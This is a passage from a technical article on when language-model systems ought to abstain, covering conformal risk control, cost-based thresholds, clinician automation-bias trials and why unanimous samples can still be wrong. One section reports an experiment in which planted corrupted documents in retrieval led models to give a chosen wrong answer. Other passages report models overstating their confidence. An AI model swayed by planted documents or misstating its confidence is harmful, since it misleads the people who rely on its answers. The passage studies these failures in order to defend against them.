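| 90% | 39% | 51% |
| 80% | 54% | 82% |
| 50% | 83% | Impossible |

The minimum amount of abstention is almost the same for the two limits, but the amount actually needed differs widely between them as the score gets worse. With a useless score, abstaining still lowers the overall error rate but not the selective risk.

Real scores are often in the lower half of this table. Kotte compared six scores on eight datasets, and agreement among samples ranked answers best on seven of them, with a ranking accuracy of 60% to 82%. Thresholds that Kotte tuned without any guarantee reached a low error rate only by abstaining on 85% to 87% of inputs. The minimum abstention rate at a 10% error limit averaged 36% for multiple-choice questions, 40% for extracting names and 58% for factual questions.

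Combining several scores raised ranking accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and it never allowed Kotte to certify a limit that no single score could meet.

### What abstention cost in experiments

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on an early Gemini Pro model. They used the greedy version of the match count, with ten samples at temperature 0.9, and compared it with the expected match count and the log-probability of the answer at temperature zero.

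One dataset, Temporal Sequences, contains puzzles about people's schedules. A typical puzzle asks when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where several witnesses saw her that day. With 3,200 calibration questions, conformal risk control gave these results:

| Limit on overall error | Score | Measured error | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% |
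| 10% | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% |
| 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% |
| 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% |
| 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% |

Halving the limit roughly tripled the abstention rate for all three scores. The system got 12.3% of the questions wrong in a run where it hardly ever abstained, so the base error rate was about 12%. To reach an error rate of 3.5%, a perfect score would have needed about 9% abstention, while the expected match count needed 33.1%.

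On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the system using the match count always abstained at a 10% limit when it had 300 or more calibration questions. Apparently, more than 10% of all answers were both wrong and matched by all ten samples. Ten is the highest possible match count, so the only stricter setting is to answer nothing.

With the expected match count, the system met the same limit at 7.1% overall error but abstained on 65.3% of the questions. Dividing 7.1% by the coverage of 34.7% gives a selective risk of about 20%, roughly the same as with almost no abstention. The test set had only 200 questions, so these figures are imprecise. The log-probability did better here, with a selective risk of about 14% at 54.4% abstention.

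Small calibration sets made the abstention rate erratic. With match counts and a 10% limit on Temporal Sequences, the average rate was 21.4% with 10 calibration questions, 58.3% with 15 and 13.5% with 20. The rate jumps because the number of allowed errors is rounded down to a whole number. At a 10% limit, conformal risk control allows no accepted errors among either 10 or 15 questions, and avoiding errors on all 15 requires a stricter threshold. With 20 questions, it allows one error. A team with a 10% limit and few labeled cases would therefore do better with 19 or 29 cases than with 15 or 25. At a 5% limit, 10 or 15 questions are too few for any finite threshold, so the system always abstained.

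Zhang and colleagues tested newer but much smaller models. With Qwen3-8B and semantic entropy, the selective risk on TriviaQA was 19% at 79% coverage, 9% at 60% and 3% at 46%. Risk fell with coverage, as it should, unlike in the Gemini Pro experiment, but the two experiments used different models, scores and ways of judging answers. Abstention works poorly when a model lacks most of the knowledge a task needs. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the same model and score still had a selective risk of 29% when the system abstained on 80% of the questions.

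### When acting is worth the risk

The curve shows the available combinations of risk and coverage, but choosing among them requires knowing what errors and abstentions cost. Let W be the cost of a wrong action, A the cost of abstaining and p the probability that the action is wrong, with right actions costing nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of p × W, so the system should act only if

p < A / W

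This is Chow's rule with the costs in any unit.

Suppose ransomware is spreading, and the system can either isolate a server now or wait 15 minutes for an operator. During the wait, the malware destroys data worth $20,000. Isolating the wrong server costs $50,000, including the time it takes to notice the mistake. The system should act if the probability of error is below 40%. If the action were instead to block one address, and a wrong block cost $2,000, the system should act at any level of confidence, because waiting would cost more than a mistake.

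Suppose the attack is over and the team must choose which operating system to install on the servers next month. A wrong choice again costs $50,000, but waiting for an analyst costs only $200, so the limit is 0.4%, a hundred times stricter. A single threshold for every decision would be far too strict for containment or too lenient for the upgrade.

The analyst can also be wrong. If D is the cost of the delay and q is the probability that a person chooses wrongly after the system abstains, the cost of abstaining is D + q × W. The system should then act if

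p < D / W + q

If the analyst would make the wrong choice in 10% of these cases, the limit for the upgrade rises from 0.4% to 10.4%. When advice can wait, how well the human decides therefore matters far more than the delay.

Some research, such as *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a paper on checking scientific claims, assigns no penalty to abstaining. The paper penalizes wrongly supporting a claim most and wrongly refuting one less. With A = 0, the system could never act under the rule. The paper avoids this by also requiring a certain coverage, but whoever chooses that coverage then has to account for the downside of abstaining that the formula omits.

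Because selective risk is an average, a system can meet a limit on it and still act on individual cases where the cost rule calls for abstaining. Suppose a system acts on 90 cases that each have a 2% probability of error and on ten that each have a 32% probability. Its selective risk is 5%, which meets a 5% limit. But if abstaining costs a tenth as much as a wrong action, the system should still abstain on the ten doubtful cases.

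On Temporal Sequences, for example, match counts gave 4.2% error at 20.9% abstention with one threshold, and 1.5% error at 40.5% abstention with a stricter one. The stricter threshold withholds answers to another 19.6% of the questions and removes 2.7 percentage points of error, so about one in seven of the newly withheld answers was wrong. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as an abstention.

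### Leaving the decision to the model

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler approach, in which the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer and the model decides when to abstain. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, answered almost every question regardless of the penalty, even on a benchmark of very hard expert questions. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of λ points, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% for a penalty of 100.

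The researchers then applied the rule outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. This improved the average result of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. Every average was still below zero, the score of a system that always abstains. The models overstated their confidence so much that the correct rule still allowed too many answers. Designers who use a consistency score face the same problem, because nine matching answers out of ten do not mean a 10% probability of error.

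Models also tend not to abstain on medical benchmarks. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions, some of them altered. Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than altering the questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. But in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) found that models tested on another benchmark, MedQAbstain, often committed to an answer even when they had the option to decline.

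Yang and Wu also tested whether it helps to let a model ask for more information. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence about each. When it could only diagnose or abstain, Qwen 3.8 27B made 105 right and 32 wrong diagnoses and abstained 63 times. In a second test, it could diagnose, hand the case to a clinician, or ask for one more piece of evidence before doing either.

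The extra option made the results worse overall. The model made 78 right and 30 wrong diagnoses, so coverage fell from 68.5% to 54% while selective risk rose from 23% to 28%. It avoided 14 of the earlier 32 errors but lost 43 of the 105 right diagnoses, and it made some new errors. With more information, the model also made diagnoses more often, but not more accurately. It made a diagnosis after 68% of the questions it chose itself and after 57% of randomly chosen ones, and about two thirds of those diagnoses were right in both cases. When it already had all the evidence, it still asked for more half the time. About half of the feedback requests in Hammar and colleagues' security system were also unnecessary.

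### Models trained to abstain

Another approach is to train the model to say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues compared three such methods against thresholds on semantic entropy. R-Tuning trains a model on examples where the answer to questions beyond its knowledge is "I don't know". TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO also uses reinforcement learning but adjusts the rewards during training.

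A fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one model answers 5% of all questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives far fewer wrong answers in total, but also far fewer right ones. We can't tell from these totals which model is better at recognizing its errors, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its best 5%.

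They therefore set the semantic entropy threshold to match each trained model's coverage, and averaged the selective risk over three small models and three sets of factual questions. They also tried the threshold on models they had first trained to answer more accurately, without any reward for abstaining.

| Method | Selective risk of the trained model | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
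|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% |

Only TruthRL did better than a threshold on the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split selective risk into two parts. At coverage c,

selective risk = μ/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D

where μ is the original model's error rate, G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

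For example, suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 30 answers, 18 of them wrong. That leaves 12 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 17%. If training also corrects five of those 12 errors, the selective risk falls to 10%, even though the system abstains on the same questions.

TruthRL's advantage came from having learned to answer better. The semantic entropy threshold was just as good at choosing what to withhold. On average, 84.6% of the questions it withheld were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. This explains why ordinary accuracy training almost closed the gap. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations, combined with accuracy training, did slightly better than TruthRL, with an average selective risk of 26.0%.

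Designers can also adjust a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining, but in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than five percentage points. With TruthRL, a security team that wants bold advice during an attack and cautious advice afterwards would need to train two models, and might not get the difference it wants. Accuracy training often made semantic entropy worse at ranking the Llama model's answers, so a team that retrains its model has to recheck both the score and the threshold.

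These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions with short factual answers. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models or for agents that carry out tasks.

### What people do with wrong advice, and with none

The argument for abstaining in high-stakes work rests on the harm that wrong advice does to human decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this effect with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

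The physicians who got flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points in each of those cases. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

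This is strong evidence that trained professionals do not reliably catch a model's errors. It does not show how much abstaining would help, because the comparison group got correct advice on every case. A system that abstains gives the physician no advice, and designers usually assume that people then decide as well as they would have without the system.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. An AI model, not a language model, estimated the probability of each condition. The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. One group saw every prediction for those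 six. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

| Conditions with mostly wrong predictions | No AI | AI shows the prediction | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

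Wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 points, and abstaining recovered only five of them. The remaining seven-point difference between abstaining and no AI was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Clinicians were less likely to treat a condition when they saw that the system had abstained on it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that an abstention was not a prediction either way. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may still have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. Another possible reason is that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily.

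The order of the cases could also have contributed, because every clinician treated the patients without AI first. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, as they would if the clinicians had grown tired. However, when the system abstained, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support tools before, compared with 13 among those who had not. Tiredness would not easily explain this difference, but the researchers did not test it for significance, and the experienced group contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

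The experiment gave abstention an advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A consistency threshold has to work without the diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through and withhold more of the correct ones.

A security operator could misread an abstention in the same way. If the system recommends two actions but abstains on whether to isolate the database server, the operator may conclude that the server is safe. So the notice should say that the system has not ruled out isolating the server and that the operator still has to decide.

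In the cost rule, q should be the error rate of people who know that the system has abstained. That rate was 45% in this study, compared with 38% for the same kind of decision without AI. If the difference is real, a team that measures q on operators working without the system will underestimate how often people err after it abstains, and will set its threshold too high.

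## Wrong answers that every sample repeats

A consistency threshold can block a wrong answer only if the samples disagree, and sometimes every sample gives the same wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, describe an exam question about a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke and now has a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia. They asked a language model eight times which bacterium was responsible. All eight answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a typical cause of pneumonia caught outside a hospital. The correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*. The explanations showed some care, and one ruled out tuberculosis before reaching its conclusion, but none used the patient's week in hospital as evidence.

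### From agreement to correctness

The argument for trusting agreement has four steps:

1. Each sample is a separate attempt at the question.
2. An attempt can go wrong in many different ways.
3. Several wrong attempts will therefore rarely give the same answer.
4. If all the attempts give the same answer, it is probably right.

Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time on every question, and eight samples err independently. All eight would be wrong in 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, of cases. If there were three equally likely wrong options, all eight would choose the same one about 3 times in 100 million. All eight would be right in 5.8% of cases, so unanimous votes would be rare and almost always right.

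The weak point is the assumption that the error rate is 30% on every question. The samples do not influence one another, but they all come from the same model and prompt. If the model is always wrong on 30% of the questions and always right on the rest, its average error rate is still 30%, but all eight samples are wrong on every question it misses. Real models are between these extremes.

Taking more samples does not filter out a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time. An answer that the model gives 90% of the time has a 43% chance of appearing in all of eight samples and a 19% chance of appearing in all of 16, so requiring 16 matching samples filters out more of these answers, right or wrong. But an answer that the model gives 99.9% of the time will almost always pass both tests. More samples can even reduce accuracy under majority voting, because when the model's most probable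 answer is wrong, they make a wrong majority more likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of hard science questions for one small model and 66% for another.

How much agreement should raise an operator's trust depends on how often it occurs with right and with wrong answers:

odds of being right, given high agreement = odds of being right overall × (share of right answers with high agreement / share of wrong answers with high agreement)

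When the ratio is close to one, agreement is almost no evidence.

### How often wrong answers match

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured directly whether errors scatter. He took eight samples per problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give answer a, this is

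chance of a match = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. For six wrong samples that split four to two, it is (12 + 2)/30, or 47%.

Althoubi ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models both with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer. The model's parameters were the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. These are the results for the version with 8 billion parameters:

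| Benchmark | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics, open answer) | 14% | 26% |
| AMC (mathematics, open answer) | 22% | 25% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answer) | 38% | 51% |
| GPQA (science, four options) | 65% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro (general, ten options) | 60% | 75% |

If wrong answers were spread evenly across the options, two wrong answers to the same question would match 33% of the time with four options and 11% of the time with ten. The errors on MMLU-Pro are therefore far more concentrated than an even spread would produce. Errors scatter roughly as the argument requires only on the hardest mathematics problems.

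Reasoning raised the chance of a match on every benchmark, and also did so for the 32-billion-parameter version. The two modes get different problems wrong, which could have distorted the comparison, but the result held when Althoubi used only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. With reasoning, fewer wrong answers reach a consistency threshold, but a larger share of them probably pass it. For the smaller model on MATH-500, agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones 91.8% of the time with reasoning, compared with 95.2% without it.

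### Misconceptions, option order and shared documents

Samples can repeat the same error when training has tied the symptoms to the wrong bacterium, as in the pneumonia question. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give a similar example in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of how the researchers ordered the options. The base version changed its answer with the order, so a consistency threshold could have caught its error if the samples had used different orders.

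A model may also prefer an option because of its position. Kaihua Ding tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, an audit that mainly covers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On 48 GPQA questions, Ding drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content, although D was the right answer to a quarter of the original questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for the mini model and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but 48 questions are too few to establish the size of the drop.

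If every sample lists the answer options in the same order, a model that favors a certain position can look confident in the answer listed there. Shuffling the options separately for each sample makes this bias show up as disagreement, which a threshold can detect, and requires no extra samples.

Shared documents are harder to deal with. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of texts and adds what it finds to the prompt. If those texts are wrong, the same error is in the prompt for every sample. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a panel of three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2). For each of 100 questions, all three models were given the same five documents. The researchers replaced some of the documents with texts that supported a planted wrong answer.

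| Corrupted documents out of five | Planted answer given | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

In the table, agreement is high when the documents are all sound or all corrupted, and lower when they conflict. This differs slightly from the researchers' description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement measures whether the documents are consistent with one another, so a threshold on it cannot distinguish 2% error from 99% error. Using models from three companies did not help because all the models were given the same documents.

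Mohanty and colleagues point to a better design, in which the model answers from each document separately and the system then compares the answers. A corrupted document can affect only the answer drawn from it, but the design still fails if most of the documents are corrupted.

### No threshold above unanimity

Wang and colleagues studied a medical system that samples eight answers with explanations. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for documents on the disputed points, adds them to the prompt and asks again. It stops when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and all the questions were multiple choice.

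| Benchmark | All eight first answers agree | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, this amounts to 746 unanimous votes, of which 100 were wrong. Independent errors would have produced practically none.

With eight samples, the strictest agreement threshold requires all eight to agree. If 13.4% of unanimous answers are wrong, no agreement threshold can keep selective risk within a 10% limit unless the system abstains on every question. Semantic entropy has the same problem because it is zero for every unanimous vote.

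Agreement in the first round is still useful for the other questions. When the system reached agreement only in the fourth round, 58.2% of its answers were wrong. But ranking answers by their final agreement placed right answers above wrong ones only 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The system keeps asking until the answers agree, and the prompt for later rounds instructs the model to answer "towards lower entropy" (with less variation). A threshold for such a system therefore has to use the votes from before the deliberation.

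### Comparing the reasons behind a vote

Wang and colleagues developed a method, ProbeGuard, to look for differences between right and wrong unanimous votes, starting with the eight explanations. They expected explanations of a right answer to cite the same mechanism, and explanations of a shared error to diverge because there is no true mechanism to cite.

ProbeGuard extracts the concluding sentences of each explanation. A small entailment model then estimates how strongly each conclusion in a pair supports the other. ProbeGuard takes the lower of the two estimates for each pair and averages these over all 28 pairs. The resulting score ranked right unanimous votes above wrong ones 58.7% of the time on MedQA and 61.3% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro.

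This is a weak signal, and the pneumonia case suggests why. All eight explanations there rested on the assumption that the patient had caught the infection outside the hospital. Samples that share a misconception can give the same reasoning as well as the same answer. The extraction rule may also lose much of the reasoning, because it selects sentences with words such as "correct" and "therefore". The researchers' own example of an extracted conclusion only states which option is most accurate, and such sentences will look alike whenever the answers agree.

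### Asking again with counter-evidence

ProbeGuard also challenges each unanimous vote. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. All eight candidates then answer again with these documents in the prompt and an instruction to reconsider the answer and change it only if the evidence warrants it.

In the pneumonia case, one query was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. All eight new answers switched to *Staphylococcus aureus*. The documents contained nothing unusual, but the search had drawn attention to the detail that the model had ignored in its explanations.

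Across the three main benchmarks, the majority abandoned its original answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong votes and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Control experiments on MedQA showed that this effect depended on the documents' content. The instruction alone overturned none of the 746 votes, and irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong ones. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0% of wrong votes and 3.6% of right ones, almost as many as the full probe.

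These percentages make the probe seem more useful than it is, because right votes are far more common than wrong ones. On MedQA, the probe overturned 14 of the 100 wrong votes and about 27 of the 646 right ones, so about two thirds of the votes it overturned were right. If the system withheld only the overturned votes, the error rate among the answers it gave would fall from 13.4% to 12.2%, and 86 of those answers would still be wrong.

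ProbeGuard gets more information from the probe by counting how many candidates keep their answer instead of using only the majority. Combined with the comparison of explanations, this count ranked right unanimous votes above wrong ones 68.5% of the time on MedQA. The probe took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for answering the question.

Counter-evidence affected the other two models very differently. It overturned up to 54.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong votes but also up to 28.3% of its right ones. For HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model of the same size, it overturned 15.4% of wrong votes and 3.7% of right ones on MedQA. A team would need to run the probe on its own model before deciding how much weight to give an overturned vote.

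### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues set the threshold for unanimous questions separately, using Learn then Test with a 15% limit on selective risk and 95% confidence. On average over 50 random splits of the MedQA data, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, or about 32% of all questions in the benchmark, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

However, the error rate of unanimous answers was already 13.4%, so a system that returned all of them would have met the 15% limit on this benchmark. The available data could not have confirmed this, because showing that a 13.4% error rate is below 15% takes roughly 1,500 unanimous calibration questions, even when testing only one threshold. At this limit, ProbeGuard lowers the error rate enough that a few hundred cases can certify it is below 15%.

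The improvement also means withholding right answers. If these rates held for all 746 unanimous votes, the system would withhold about 333 answers, 270 of them right and 63 wrong, or about four right answers for each wrong one.

At a limit of 10%, where unanimity alone fails, the method certified nothing until the researchers added more unanimous questions to the calibration set. It then answered 21.9% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average across specialties. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of unanimous votes were wrong, and the selective risk was 19.1% even with the 15% limit, although this is based on only 42 questions.

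All three models have about 8 billion parameters, and the questions were multiple choice. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether the method works for free-text clinical questions or whether clinicians would find the record of dissenting answers and counter-evidence useful.

### An audit of GPT-4.1 and Claude

Larger models also repeat their mistakes. For the main part of Ding's audit, 53 students in a graduate course drew the 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models on GPQA and AIME questions, with each student taking 50 samples per question. The correlation between agreement among samples and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was generally higher on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a chance match is unlikely.

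The results on GPQA show what a threshold of 80% agreement would achieve:

| Model | Majority answers wrong | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

With GPT-4.1, abstaining on 23% of the questions lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The model reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the questions it got right and 71% of those it got wrong, so high agreement multiplied the odds of being right by only 1.2, compared with about 1.6 for the mini model.

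Many of these errors did not depend on the wording of the prompt. Each student wrote their own prompt, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question.

Ding repeated the test on three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples per question. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. The sample is small and Ding could not control the temperature, so these results support the GPT-4.1 finding but don't establish it for Claude.

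The absolute error rates may be unreliable. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the GPQA questions and Opus 4.7's on 58%. In Althoubi's experiment, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer in at least half its samples on 53% of the same benchmark without reasoning and 66% with it. It would be surprising if such a small model really did better. The students' prompts may have lowered the scores, and Ding acknowledges that some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer in every sample is counted as unanimously wrong.

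### Newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Each model gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 94% of the questions.

A threshold of five out of five matching answers would work well here. GPT-5's majority answer was wrong on about ten questions, so at most about 1% of its unanimous answers were wrong. For Claude Opus 4, the maximum is about 2%. Some of these practice questions may have been in the training data, but the models scored about as well on a newer test that could not have been in it.

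Ku concludes that the errors of frontier models are deterministic, because a wrong answer typically came back all five times. GPT-5's results only partly fit this conclusion. Its first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them, so most of these errors did not recur in all five answers, although the other 10 may well have.

Option order made little difference to the newer models. Shuffling the options changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five of the 1,037 questions. But GPT-5 got almost all of the questions right in any order, so this result does not rule out position bias on questions that are hard for it.

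The selective risk of unanimous answers thus ranges from about 1% for GPT-5 on law school questions to 79% for an 8-billion-parameter model on expert medical questions. Much of the difference must come from how hard the questions are for the model, so a team cannot assume that a figure from someone else's benchmark will hold for its own questions.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a different kind of consistency. Each model produced something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judged whether its own output met the original instructions. More consistent models also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a collection checked by physicians, even after the researchers accounted for medical benchmark scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept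 did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about that concept. The result is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it has little bearing on whether to trust a particular answer.

### Other confidence signals

When all samples agree, the level of agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones, but another signal might. Wang and colleagues compared several signals on MedQA. The table shows each signal's ranking accuracy on all questions and on those with a unanimous first vote.

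| Signal | All questions | Unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the first round | 67.7% | 50% |
| Confidence the model states from 0 to 100 | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ProbeGuard | 69.6% | 68.5% |

Over all questions, ProbeGuard was only two points better than simple agreement in the first round. Its advantage is on unanimous questions, which agreement can't rank because it is the same for all of them. Token probabilities did almost as well on these questions and require no search for counter-evidence. Adding them to ProbeGuard raised its ranking accuracy on unanimous questions to 73.0%.

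Over all MedQA questions, however, token probabilities were worse than chance, with wrong answers tending to have higher probabilities than right ones. Althoubi found a similar reversal in Qwen3-8B. When he combined six signals, a high probability for the final answer counted in favor of correctness if the model answered without reasoning, but against it if the model reasoned first. The chain of reasoning may already have committed the model to an answer, so that the final probability reflects the strength of that commitment.

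Agreement generally predicts correctness better than signals taken from a single answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device Apple model. Agreement among five samples beat the best of four signals that take less compute by 19 percentage points of ranking accuracy on trivia and by 11 on school arithmetic. In Ding's audit, agreement also had the highest correlation with correctness on GPQA, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but the audit used only 50 questions for this comparison, too few to establish a difference between the two.

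In Althoubi's experiments, combining agreement with five other signals looked better on the mathematics problems he had used to fit the combination, but gained nothing on average on four other benchmarks. These tests covered all questions together. The MedQA results suggest using agreement first and adding other signals only when the vote is unanimous.

When a model guesses on a four-option question, it will be right a quarter of the time, and no signal can distinguish those lucky guesses from its wrong ones. Althoubi estimated that 53% of the right answers from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on GPQA were lucky guesses. If that is right, even a perfect signal could reach a ranking accuracy of only 73.5%.

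### Rewording the question

Varying the prompt for each sample tests whether an answer depends on incidental details. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions, shuffling the options, reordering the examples in the prompt or paraphrasing the text. Average accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time under every variation, yet its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%.

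The researchers call an answer prompt-agnostic if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce it at least 80% of the time. Many errors on Med-HALT were not prompt-agnostic, so rewording the prompt would expose them. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, were prompt-agnostic. Rewording therefore helps catch guesses and fragile answers, but not falsehoods the model has learned firmly.

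Ganesh and colleagues also argue that common hallucination detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. They compared four detectors on three benchmarks. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark combinations, and between right and wrong answers in six. Their claim is too strong, since the scores sometimes did differ with correctness, but none of the detectors separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where errors were most persistent. The models were old and small, the newest being Llama 3, and the test compared averages, which can hide useful differences between individual answers.

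Retrieving documents made more answers consistently right, but it also made some persistent errors inconsistent, because rewording a question changed which documents the search returned. This inconsistency could help a system with a consistency threshold, which can block errors that vary, although the researchers treat it as a drawback. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, every model read the same documents. If a system instead reworded the question and searched again for each sample, the wrong answers could differ.

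### Asking a different model

Models trained differently might not share misconceptions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that when each model's own samples agreed, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters disagreed with one another more on wrong answers than on correct ones. Adding this disagreement to the uncertainty score improved decisions about when to abstain.

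*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a second model to compute the probability of each token in the first model's answer, without having to write an answer of its own. If the second model assigns the answer a low probability, the system abstains.

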